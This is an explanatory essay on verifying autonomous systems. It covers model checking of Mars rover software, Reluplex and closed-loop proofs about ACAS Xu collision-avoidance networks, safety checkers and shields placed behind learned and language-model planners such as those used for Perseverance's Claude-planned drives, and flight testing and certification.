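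Faults between parallel tasks are harder to find because they may depend on exact timing. Suppose two tasks each check whether a block of memory is free and then claim it. If both check before either claims it, they will overwrite each other's data. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third such task raises this to more than 5 trillion, so ordinary testing will try only a tiny fraction. A model checker covers every possible order, and saves work by not exploring again from states it has already reached.

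A model checker could not explore all of Curiosity's software at once, so JPL's engineers applied one called Spin to critical parts, including the system that stores files in flash memory. File storage was a sensible choice because a problem with it had made the rover Spirit reboot repeatedly in January 2004, less than three weeks after landing. When a model checker finds no fault, the result holds for the model it explored, which may be simpler than the flight code.

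In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues studied the decisions a more independent rover might make by adding a decision-making program to a simulated Curiosity. They used different methods to check different parts of the system, because a method suited to the program's choices may not suit the software that carries them out. Such checks could establish, for example, that the program never orders a drive while the arm is extended.

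Such results, like the proof that Perseverance's scheduler always finishes, concern software faults and mission logic. None of them establishes that the ground will support the rover. Even if fault-free code sends the drive command at the right time, the wheels can still break through a crust like the one that trapped Spirit.

### When the model is wrong

All these proofs apply only within their models. Jeannin and colleagues' theorem does not apply if the intruder turns or the pilot takes six seconds to respond instead of five. Recorded encounters have an advantage here because they may contain behaviour that nobody thought to model.

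A formal proof requires precisely stated assumptions, so a computer can check them during flight. Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that derives such checks from the model. For example, an avoidance system could test whether the ownship has begun to climb within five seconds of the advisory, or whether the closing speed has changed. A statistical encounter model is harder to monitor this way, because one unusual manoeuvre doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong.

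This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but the guarantee no longer holds once one of them fails. In the example above, two level aircraft need 10.6 seconds if the pilot may take 5 seconds to respond. If the advisory comes at the last safe moment and the pilot has done nothing after 5 seconds, only 5.6 seconds remain, and the pilot must respond immediately. Some assumptions are also hard to check. For example, the game requires a limit on the intruder's acceleration, which ACAS X does not track.

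## Proofs about neural networks that replace the aircraft tables

The table for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, was too large for the memory of older certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in far less space. A neural network is a formula with many numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table for climbs and descents entry by entry, but nobody can check a network this way because it gives an answer for every possible input instead of a finite list of states. A proof about a network therefore has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. To show that aircraft stay apart, the proof must also cover how they move after each advisory.

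### Fitting the table into memory

ACAS Xu can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or issue "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The choice depends on seven variables, including the intruder's distance, bearing and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million states and five values for each, which takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced the number of states by a factor of 180. Older avionics could have held about 120 megabytes. Modern hardware can easily store 2 gigabytes, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

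The team first tried decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of comparisons such as "is the intruder closer than 10,000 feet?". Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in over 6 per cent of states. A network with about 600,000 weights took up 2.4 megabytes and gave a different advisory in 2 per cent of states.

A network can match the table's numbers closely and still choose different advisories. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 10.0 and "weak left" a cost of 10.4. A network that estimates them at 10.3 and 10.1 picks the wrong advisory, while one that estimates them at 9.7 and 10.7 picks the right one, although every error is 0.3. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, a measure of error that penalises the network more for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of another.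 The network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories with this loss, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with an ordinary one.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, using the network resulted in 12.7 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 100,000 encounters, compared with 15.5 for the table. The network can do better than the table it copies because the table uses the values of the nearest stored state, which makes its advisories change abruptly, while the network's values vary smoothly between states.

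But the network took 50 times as long to run. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These ran slightly faster than the table, but the first set was less safe. The next comparison used 10 million encounters and an updated table.

| System | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal |
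|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first set | 18.5 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 15.6 | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 14.5 | 3.1% |

The jump came from a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks represent sudden jumps poorly, so the team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output by formula. The asymmetric loss had also widened the gap between the best advisory and the next best, so the online costs, which ACAS X adds in flight, often no longer changed the choice when they should have. The team retrained the networks to match the choice that the table makes after the online costs are added.

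The final difference in safety was 21 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 10 million encounters, which could be due to chance. In simulation, the networks were about as safe as the table but produced somewhat more reversals.

### How a proof covers every input

These networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network computes a linear function of its inputs.

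Take a network with one input x, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and output y = a − 2b. The units divide the possible inputs into three regions.

| Input | Unit a | Unit b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | on | off | x |
| Above 1 | on | on | 2 − x |

The fourth combination, with a off and b on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. The network's output reaches 1 at x = 1. Testing only at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would miss this, since the outputs there are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Checking the formula in each region proves that the output never exceeds 1.

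A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations in practice.

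Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. During the search, it allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects them.

For example, suppose we want to know whether any x between 0 and 2 makes the small network output at least 0.8. Reluplex could start with everything at 0 and set y to 0.8. Since y = a − 2b, it then sets a to 0.8. But the input to unit a is still 0, so Reluplex corrects it by setting x to 0.8. The input to unit b is now −0.2 and its output is 0, which is correct. Reluplex has found an answer without considering separate cases for either unit.

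If repairs to the same unit keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In the experiments it did so after five attempts. It also identifies units that cannot change state. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.8, for instance, the input to unit b lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the unit must be off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

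### What Reluplex found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties on an early prototype of the 45 networks. Five properties held on every network tested, including one that requires "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The table shows the other five.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all 42 |
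| Intruder distant and much slower: cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

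Six of the ten properties, counting the first row, held on every network tested. The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the aircraft table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

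The queries that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small, so its developers did not claim its answers were fully guaranteed.

### The same networks in today's competitions

Verification tools now compete every year on a shared set of networks, and the ACAS Xu prototypes were still among them in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

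The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, encloses each uncertain unit between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest limit on the output. In the small network above, with x between 0 and 2, unit a is always on but unit b may be on or off. In either state, b is at least (x − 1)/2, so the output, x − 2b, is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the limit for the whole range without splitting it into cases. When the lines are too loose to prove or disprove a limit, the tool splits the problem and repeats the method on each part, often running many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

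For properties of a single output, the ACAS Xu networks no longer seem to be a hard test. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is a worked example that shows how to verify all the competition's ACAS Xu properties, and it is part of the documentation for a 2026 software release. The 2026 competition also includes much larger networks for recognising images.

Rounding still causes difficulty because many tools analyze networks using exact arithmetic, while the computers that run them round every result. An input very close to a limit may therefore violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026, but acknowledge that no rule based on a particular computer can fully resolve them.

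### A correct advisory may not prevent a collision

Even a correct output may come too late to help the aircraft. The property in the first row of the table above covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If they are at the same height, an NMAC will follow even if the network satisfies the property.

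A series of advisories can also fail even when each one suits the aircraft's positions at that moment. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the system now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend, and the two aircraft stay close.

Proving that the aircraft stay apart therefore requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows how the network and the aircraft affect each other over time. Closed-loop analysis is a separate field with its own annual competition. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe 12 test problems, including a collision avoidance system, and call reasoning about networks within physical systems a key challenge.

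### Two systems that passed

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied two simplified systems they had built. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents and resembles an early ACAS Xa, while HorizontalCAS advises turns and resembles an early ACAS Xu. They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the network could issue within each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells included an NMAC or stopped changing.

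The calculation assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so it includes some flight paths that could never happen. If it finds no NMAC, none can happen under the assumptions. If it finds one, that NMAC may be an artefact of the large cells.

The proof for VerticalCAS assumed that the intruder flew level and the pilot responded at once. It succeeded with 653,600 cells, and still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at a difference of 6. It also failed when the pilot could be three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advisories. Adding an online cost that prevented a second reversal restored the proof for pilots who accelerated as expected.

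HorizontalCAS was harder to analyse because turning changes both the distance and the direction to the intruder. The proof used 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and showed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart. But it assumed that the ownship flew at exactly 200 feet per second and that the intruder flew in a straight line at exactly 185. It also assumed that the ownship turned at exactly the expected rate, and it failed if the turn rates varied even slightly.

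The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts and trained new networks, which tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the distance. With that error, the network could keep switching between strong left and strong right.

### The prototype that failed

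In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks over almost their full range of speeds. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

They worked backwards from the NMACs. For each small group of NMAC states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the network would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no positions were left, which meant this NMAC could not happen, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a path from a safe start to an NMAC.

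They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one instead of reasoning about the network's units. Whenever they found a near mid-air collision (NMAC), they replayed the encounter without rounding to check that it still occurred.

The method usually found a real NMAC in less than a minute. In one encounter, the ownship was already moving clear of a faster intruder coming up from behind, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC, as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the failure.

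Random simulation could find some of these failures, but not the more unusual ones. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 NMACs when both aircraft stayed at the same height, and 0.07 when they started at different heights. In 150 million such runs, the ownship's speed in an NMAC was never above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found an NMAC at 964 feet per second.

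The researchers did prove safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. Those speeds are at least 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The researchers tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether the failures came from compressing the table or were already in it.

### Why the results do not conflict

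The successful proofs and the failures concern different networks and, more importantly, different speeds.

| | HorizontalCAS | ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed, feet per second | 200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed, feet per second | 185 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight |
| Ownship's response | Immediate and exact | Immediate and exact |
| Result | No NMAC possible | NMACs found |

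An ownship that is faster than the intruder can always get away eventually, but a slow one may be unable to leave a fast intruder's path in time. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, their method also proved the rounded version of the ACAS Xu prototype safe, in about a minute. The two studies agree where their conditions overlap.

A network can also be safe in closed loop even if some of its individual advisories are wrong. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, trained networks on an early version of ACAS sXu, the system for small drones. The networks matched the table's advisory in 94.4 per cent of states, and for some inputs a small change wrongly altered the advisory. The closed-loop analysis still showed that the aircraft could not collide, under its assumptions about how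 they move. Evidently, some wrong advisories do no harm because later ones correct them in time.

### Could a regulator approve such a network?

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to trace each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. This is difficult for a network, because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "turn right if the intruder approaches from the left". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on a formal proposal based on this work. The 2024 guidance does not extend to the most advanced automation, so it is better suited to a system that advises a pilot than to a drone that turns by itself.

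Developers also need an agreed process for choosing training data, testing the trained network and showing that the version on the aircraft behaves the same way. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on a standard for this process, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Such a standard can specify what evidence developers should produce, but the closed-loop results show how much that evidence depends on the speeds and pilot responses it covers.

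No certified ACAS X unit is publicly known to use a neural network. The networks in all these studies were research prototypes or simplified systems, and the official version of ACAS sXu is a table. Irfan and colleagues reported that engineers had flight-tested the table version, while tests of the network version were only planned.

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding the inputs could make approval easier. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a very large table, so engineers can check it by running it, whatever its size or internal design. Rounding usually makes the advisories slightly less precise, but the proof then applies to the system that flies, if the aircraft's computer rounds the same way.

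## Unproven planners behind a safety check

Researchers could prove even the small networks for ACAS Xu safe only at certain speeds, and a planner built on a large language model is far beyond what such proofs can cover. Designers can still use such a planner if a simpler, verifiable component checks each proposal before the machine acts on it. The checker may accept the proposal, reject it, or substitute its own action. Perseverance already works this way, since it follows a path from its planner, ENav, only after ACE has accepted it.

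### What the check has to guarantee

The planner's mistakes cannot make the machine unsafe if the check covers every hazard that matters, nothing can bypass it, and a safe fallback always exists. Suppose the fallback is safe at the start, and the check accepts an action only if the action is safe and leaves the fallback safe. The machine then stays safe at every step whatever the planner proposes, though a bad planner can make it slower or less useful.

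This holds only if the check is conservative. If the check sometimes accepts unsafe proposals, safety also depends on the quality of the planner. Suppose a check accepts 1 per cent of unsafe proposals and 90 per cent of safe ones. If 10 per cent of a planner's proposals are unsafe, about 0.12 per cent of the accepted ones will be unsafe. If half of its proposals are unsafe, about 1.1 per cent of the accepted ones will be.

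People, like software, can bypass a safety check. Perseverance has a drive mode in which it follows the path sent from Earth and ignores its own assessment of the terrain. Maimone and colleagues report that it had covered about 23 per cent of its distance in this mode by December 2025. They also describe ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which stopped the rover on two drives. For the next drive, the drivers switched off the protection that had stopped it and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. This was reasonable because the ground was firm and the rover should be able to free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres, but the drive's safety depended on their judgement instead of the usual check.

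A rover can usually stop when its plan is rejected, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent fallback. A checker for a collision avoidance system therefore has to supply a better advisory when it rejects one, which makes the checker much harder to build.

### Ranking rover paths with a neural network

Abcouwer and colleagues used a neural network to help ENav decide which paths to check first. They ran ACE on 12,000 height maps from simulated drives, testing eight rover headings at each point, and trained the network to predict where ACE would reject the rover's position. On maps not used in training, the network was right 95.3 per cent of the time. An error rate of almost 5 per cent would be unacceptable in a safety check, but here a wrong prediction only affects the order in which ENav checks paths.

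They then simulated 780 drives towards a goal 80 metres away, over ground that was steep or had many rocks. With the network, the share of planning cycles that took too long fell from 20.0 to 7.1 per cent. The rover's paths were 20.4 per cent longer than a straight line, compared with 25.4 per cent without the network. The rover reached the goal in 72.5 per cent of drives, up from 69.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

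When the team had ENav take the first safe path instead of checking further candidates, the average number of ACE runs per cycle fell from 377 to 90, and the rover reached the goal about as often as before. They used some of the saved time to consider 4,050 candidate paths instead of 1,694, which raised the success rate to 73.9 per cent. Planning 9 metres ahead instead of 6 lowered the rate to 59.9 per cent, possibly because the height map is less accurate at that distance.

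No drive in these experiments failed because the rover broke a safety limit. By the 3/n rule, 780 drives without a violation would only show that the violation rate is probably below about 0.4 per cent per drive, so the main reason for confidence in the rover's safety is that ACE still checked every path. The time savings are less certain because the team counted ACE runs and did not measure how long the network would take on the rover's own processor. That running time could cancel out the savings.

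*MLNav* tested the approach in simulation on terrain that Perseverance had recorded on Mars. The planner needed only a tenth as many collision checks as ENav, although its developers had trained it on artificial terrain. It also crossed some difficult artificial terrain where ENav ran out of time. A network often does worse on data unlike its training data, and nobody can reliably predict when, but here such a failure would only delay the rover.

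### A fallback for an aircraft

Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a fallback for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. A neural network chooses the advisory wherever it has been proven to agree with the official table, and the system uses a stored piece of the table everywhere else. This would save most of the 4 gigabytes that the full set of tables needs, and the aircraft would always have an advisory to follow.

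The team divided the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. Verification tools then worked out every advisory the network could give inside each box. A box passes if each of those advisories also appears at one of its corners. For example, if the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "clear of conflict" at the others, the network may give either of these anywhere in the box, but not "strong right". In flight, a small program finds the box that matches the current encounter and uses the network if that box passed, or the table if it did not.

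They tried this for two aircraft at the same height with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. Checking them took about two days of computing. The team's own networks failed in roughly 170 boxes (based on a list of about 4 kilobytes, at 24 bytes per box), compared with about 40,000 for the prototype networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues had tested with Reluplex.

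Covering every speed would take about 37 billion boxes, 120,000 times as many as covering the two speeds Damour and colleagues chose. They chose those two because they are usually the worst case, and expected similar decisions from slower aircraft. That expectation needs checking, since Bak and Tran found the ACAS Xu prototype safe at one pair of speeds and unsafe at others.

This check also tests whether the network agrees with the table, not whether its advisories are safe. If the table gives a bad advisory, the network passes by giving the same one. Damour and colleagues argue that matching the table is the right requirement because aviation authorities have already recognised it. They accept that a regulator may want more, so they also compared the two systems in simulated encounters. A related paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, develops the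 argument to fit the standard that SAE and EUROCAE were drafting.

Another way to keep a fallback is to let an optimiser adjust a trusted rule without replacing it. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, starts with a simple rule for drones. The rule assumes that the intruder will fly straight and picks the heading closest to the drone's goal that keeps the two aircraft a set distance apart. A fixed distance has to be large to allow for the intruder turning, so the drone often leaves its route unnecessarily. The optimiser varies the distance between 500 and 2,000 feet during the encounter but cannot override the rule.

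In their simulations, this restriction made the drone leave its route more often. At a risk ratio of 0.05, the drone left its route about 18 per cent more often with the adjusted rule than with a fully optimised system, and 31 per cent more often with a fixed distance. The comparison assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that did not react. Although the rule is easy to understand, it cannot be relied on completely, because a risk ratio of 0.05 means that one NMAC in 20 still happened.

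### Shields that leave a way out

A check that looks only at the next action may accept a move into a place with no safe exit. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) avoided this in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* with a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions from the planner's choices. Before the robot starts, a program searches for sets of possible positions from which some plan is certain to reach the goal without entering an unsafe state. The shield then forbids any action that might take the robot outside these sets, so a safe action is always available.

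In their example, a robot moves along a row of squares with an obstacle in square 5. The ground is slippery, so each move takes the robot one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. The sensors show only that the robot is in square 2 or 3. A move towards the obstacle could end in square 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks it. If the two starting squares are equally likely, the move has a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision, but the shield would block it even if the chance were one in a billion.

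The team tested shields on nine simulated tasks with an existing planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each move. Without a shield, the robot entered unsafe states between 0.5 and 192 times per run on average. With a shield it never did, and planning each move took about as long as before. Calculating a single shield for the whole task took more than an hour on three of the larger tasks, so the team stopped those calculations. Dividing the task into parts, such as the rooms of a building, let the team calculate shields for more than a million states, although these shields can forbid some safe moves.

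A shield can make a planner perform badly if the planner does not take it into account. In one task where the robot had to refuel, the average score was 742 without a shield and −262 with a shield that removed only unsafe next moves. The planner was still choosing moves based on simulated futures that the shield would later block. When the shield also removed unsafe moves from the simulations, the average score rose to 905.

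The guarantee is weaker in practice because the planner represents its belief state by a sample of possible states, which began with 10,000 in these tests. A state with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from such a sample 37 per cent of the time, and the shield cannot protect against states outside the sample. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend large samples. Such shields are better suited to rovers than to aircraft, because when an intruder may turn or climb at any moment, few encounters have a plan that is certain to work.

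### Accepting an answer only if it repeats

Sometimes a machine has no way to check on board whether an answer is right, but it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Perseverance does this when it finds its position by matching its own images to a map made from orbit. Errors in its estimated position grow as it drives, and a wrong position would misplace the areas that drivers on Earth have marked as off limits.

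The matching runs on a commercial processor that the rover carries to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, but it is not hardened against radiation. Maimone and colleagues report that a memory fault first appeared as differences of less than a millimetre between runs on identical data. A memory test then found at least 46 weak bits, which could flip from 1 to 0 within seconds. The team wrote software to avoid the parts of memory that contain them. In case more bits fail, the rover also repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres.

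On 2 February 2026, after driving 159 metres autonomously, the rover used this method to correct its position. The first run failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted them. On 16 February, the first two runs agreed. Maimone and colleagues call the 2 February result the first use of a processor without radiation hardening in the onboard safety assessment of a NASA Mars rover.

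The comparison is good at detecting random faults, such as those caused by bad memory. Suppose one run in ten goes wrong and puts the rover at a random point in a square 10 metres wide. Two runs would both go wrong and agree to within 10 centimetres only about three times in a million. But if the software matches a group of rocks to the wrong place on the map, it will probably make the same mistake on every run, so the results will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

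### Waypoints from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. These were the first drives on another planet with routes planned by generative AI, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human drivers normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover picks up new instructions. For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints.

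Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers at JPL gave Claude information from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from 10-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of values the rover reports to Earth. JPL says the simulation ensured that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says it also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables does not show how many kinds of hazard the simulation could detect. For example, it could predict trouble in loose sand only if its terrain model included loose sand.

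Engineers also reviewed the routes and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one of these changes, in a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's statement that the AI used the same images and data as human planners therefore seems too broad.

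Claude planned the general route, but the rover's ENav software still chose the path between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the rover building a height map from its own data and comparing possible paths as it drove.

Two successful drives are very weak evidence about the planner. If half of all such drives failed, two in a row would succeed one time in four. With no failures in two drives, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 78 per cent. The outcome also depended on the engineers' corrections and on ENav, which might have steered around a hazard that the waypoints didn't avoid. A better test would have Claude and human drivers plan routes for many of the same drives, and have other drivers judge the routes without knowing who planned each one.

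The drives are also weak evidence about the checks, because a check is only tested when a plan contains a serious mistake. Neither organisation reports that the simulation or ENav prevented an accident on these routes. Engineers could test the checks by putting dangerous waypoints into a plan and counting how many the simulation and the reviewers find. Such a test matters more if Claude halves the time needed to plan a route, as the engineers estimate, because the saving is real only if reviewers check the plans as carefully as before.

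### Plans that pass and are still bad

The main objection to all these designs is that a narrow check can accept a plan that is bad in ways the check does not measure. ACE does not check whether the wheels will grip, so a different planner could increase the danger while staying within ACE's limits. For example, a network that learns to avoid positions ACE would reject will tend to favour smooth ground, and loose sand is often smooth. If the old planner chose soft sand on one path in 200 and the new one on one in 20, the risk of getting stuck would be ten times higher, even though ACE had accepted every path.

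Abcouwer and colleagues saw signs of the opposite effect. They suggest that ACE tends to find narrow safe paths that disappear once the wheels slip, and that their network steered the rover towards more open ground. This may explain why the network's paths were shorter. Steering towards open ground was a helpful side effect of the training, but ACE would not have prevented a harmful one.

Designers can respond by measuring more hazards. Chiu and colleagues modified ENav to allow for wheel slip. Their version triggers a fault if the rover tries to enter ground with too high a score. The score is the greater of the slip that the network predicts and the width of its uncertainty range. If the predicted slip is 0.1 but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.6, the score is 0.55, so unfamiliar ground counts as dangerous. In tests, about one in six of the points that the network flagged was safe, so false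 alarms may rule out some usable routes. Hazards that the network misses do not weaken the existing check, because every path still has to pass ACE.

A rover can also detect some of these hazards while it drives. Perseverance's human planners expected an easy climb on one slope of the crater rim because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that the surface was much looser than expected and that many drives stopped when slip exceeded the limit. At another site, slip reached more than 94 per cent and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there. Perseverance survived both mistakes because it could stop before it got stuck. But a rover does not always detect a hazard in time. Spirit's wheels broke through the crust before anyone knew the sand was there.

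These cases also show that experienced people propose bad routes, so it would be unfair to reject an AI planner merely because its checks are incomplete. Human and AI planners should be compared by how often their routes run into hazards that the checks miss. Years of results on Mars support an estimate for human drivers. An AI planner needs its own results, because it could pass the same checks and still run into unmeasured hazards that human drivers avoid.

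## Flight tests, Mars driving and the service record

Tests and everyday use expose aircraft and rovers to conditions their designers left out of the models, and often reveal a false assumption within months. Measuring how rarely a system fails takes far longer, and neither ACAS Xa nor Perseverance has a long enough record.

### What test flights changed in ACAS Xa

In a developmental flight test, crews fly planned encounters in controlled airspace while engineers are still changing the system. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 encounters in two campaigns, according to Katz and colleagues. They could use only encounters in which the aircraft would stay safely apart. Because the plans ruled out a near mid-air collision (NMAC), these flights do not support a limit on its probability. Even 279 random encounters without an NMAC would limit that probability only to about 1 per cent per encounter, by the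 3/n rule.

The flights were more useful for checking the simulators. If a real aircraft receives an advisory later than its simulated copy in the same encounter, the simulator is wrong, and so are the safety estimates from millions of simulated encounters. The team used the flight data to correct and validate its simulators. Pilots also commented on the alerts, and the flights exposed several performance problems for the developers to fix.

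In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the tracking software. Both were outside the part of the system that designers had simulated most thoroughly, which chooses resolution advisories.

Nine months was too short to measure how many collisions the system would prevent. An aircraft that flew eight hours every day would log about 2,200 hours in that time, while jet transports have about one collision per 650 million flight hours. The evaluation could show whether pilots found the alerts acceptable, which was its main purpose.

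A similar trial of TCAS, before it entered general use, revealed problems in how the system detected other aircraft. It also led engineers to raise the height below which TCAS suppresses alerts. This made the system more acceptable in daily use, but a limit of this kind later prevented TCAS from issuing a resolution advisory before the Potomac collision. Trials on ordinary flights provide plenty of evidence about needless alerts but almost none about the rare encounters in which a suppressed alert would have mattered.

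### From a published standard to an approved unit

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, usually publish the standard for a collision avoidance system jointly. Regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions must first agree on it, and outside groups often run their own evaluations. The standard specifies the required performance and tests and contains the decision logic. The TCAS logic is written in pseudocode, a structured outline that each manufacturer turns into a program. The ACAS X logic is working code in the Julia programming language, and manufacturers receive the optimised table ready-made.

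Katz and colleagues describe the approvals that follow. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, each issue an order telling manufacturers how to build a unit to the standard, which for ACAS Xa is RTCA's DO-385A. The FAA's order is TSO-C219. A manufacturer then needs a certificate to install the unit on each type of aircraft. Regulators also set procedures for pilots and controllers. For example, a controller must stop giving separation instructions to a crew once it reports responding to a resolution advisory.

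This arrangement makes the safety evidence reusable. Engineers need to simulate and analyse the published logic only once, and each manufacturer then has to show that its unit reproduces it. The evidence no longer applies if a unit is faulty, as with the tracking faults in TCAS equipment that EUROCONTROL reported.

Approval allows airlines to install ACAS Xa but does not require it. In late 2025 TCAS was still the required system. US rules require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kilograms. The international threshold is lower, at 19 seats or 5,700 kilograms. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use well after ACAS X is introduced. They report no service results for ACAS Xa beyond the nine-month evaluation, so the long-run record is essentially that of TCAS.

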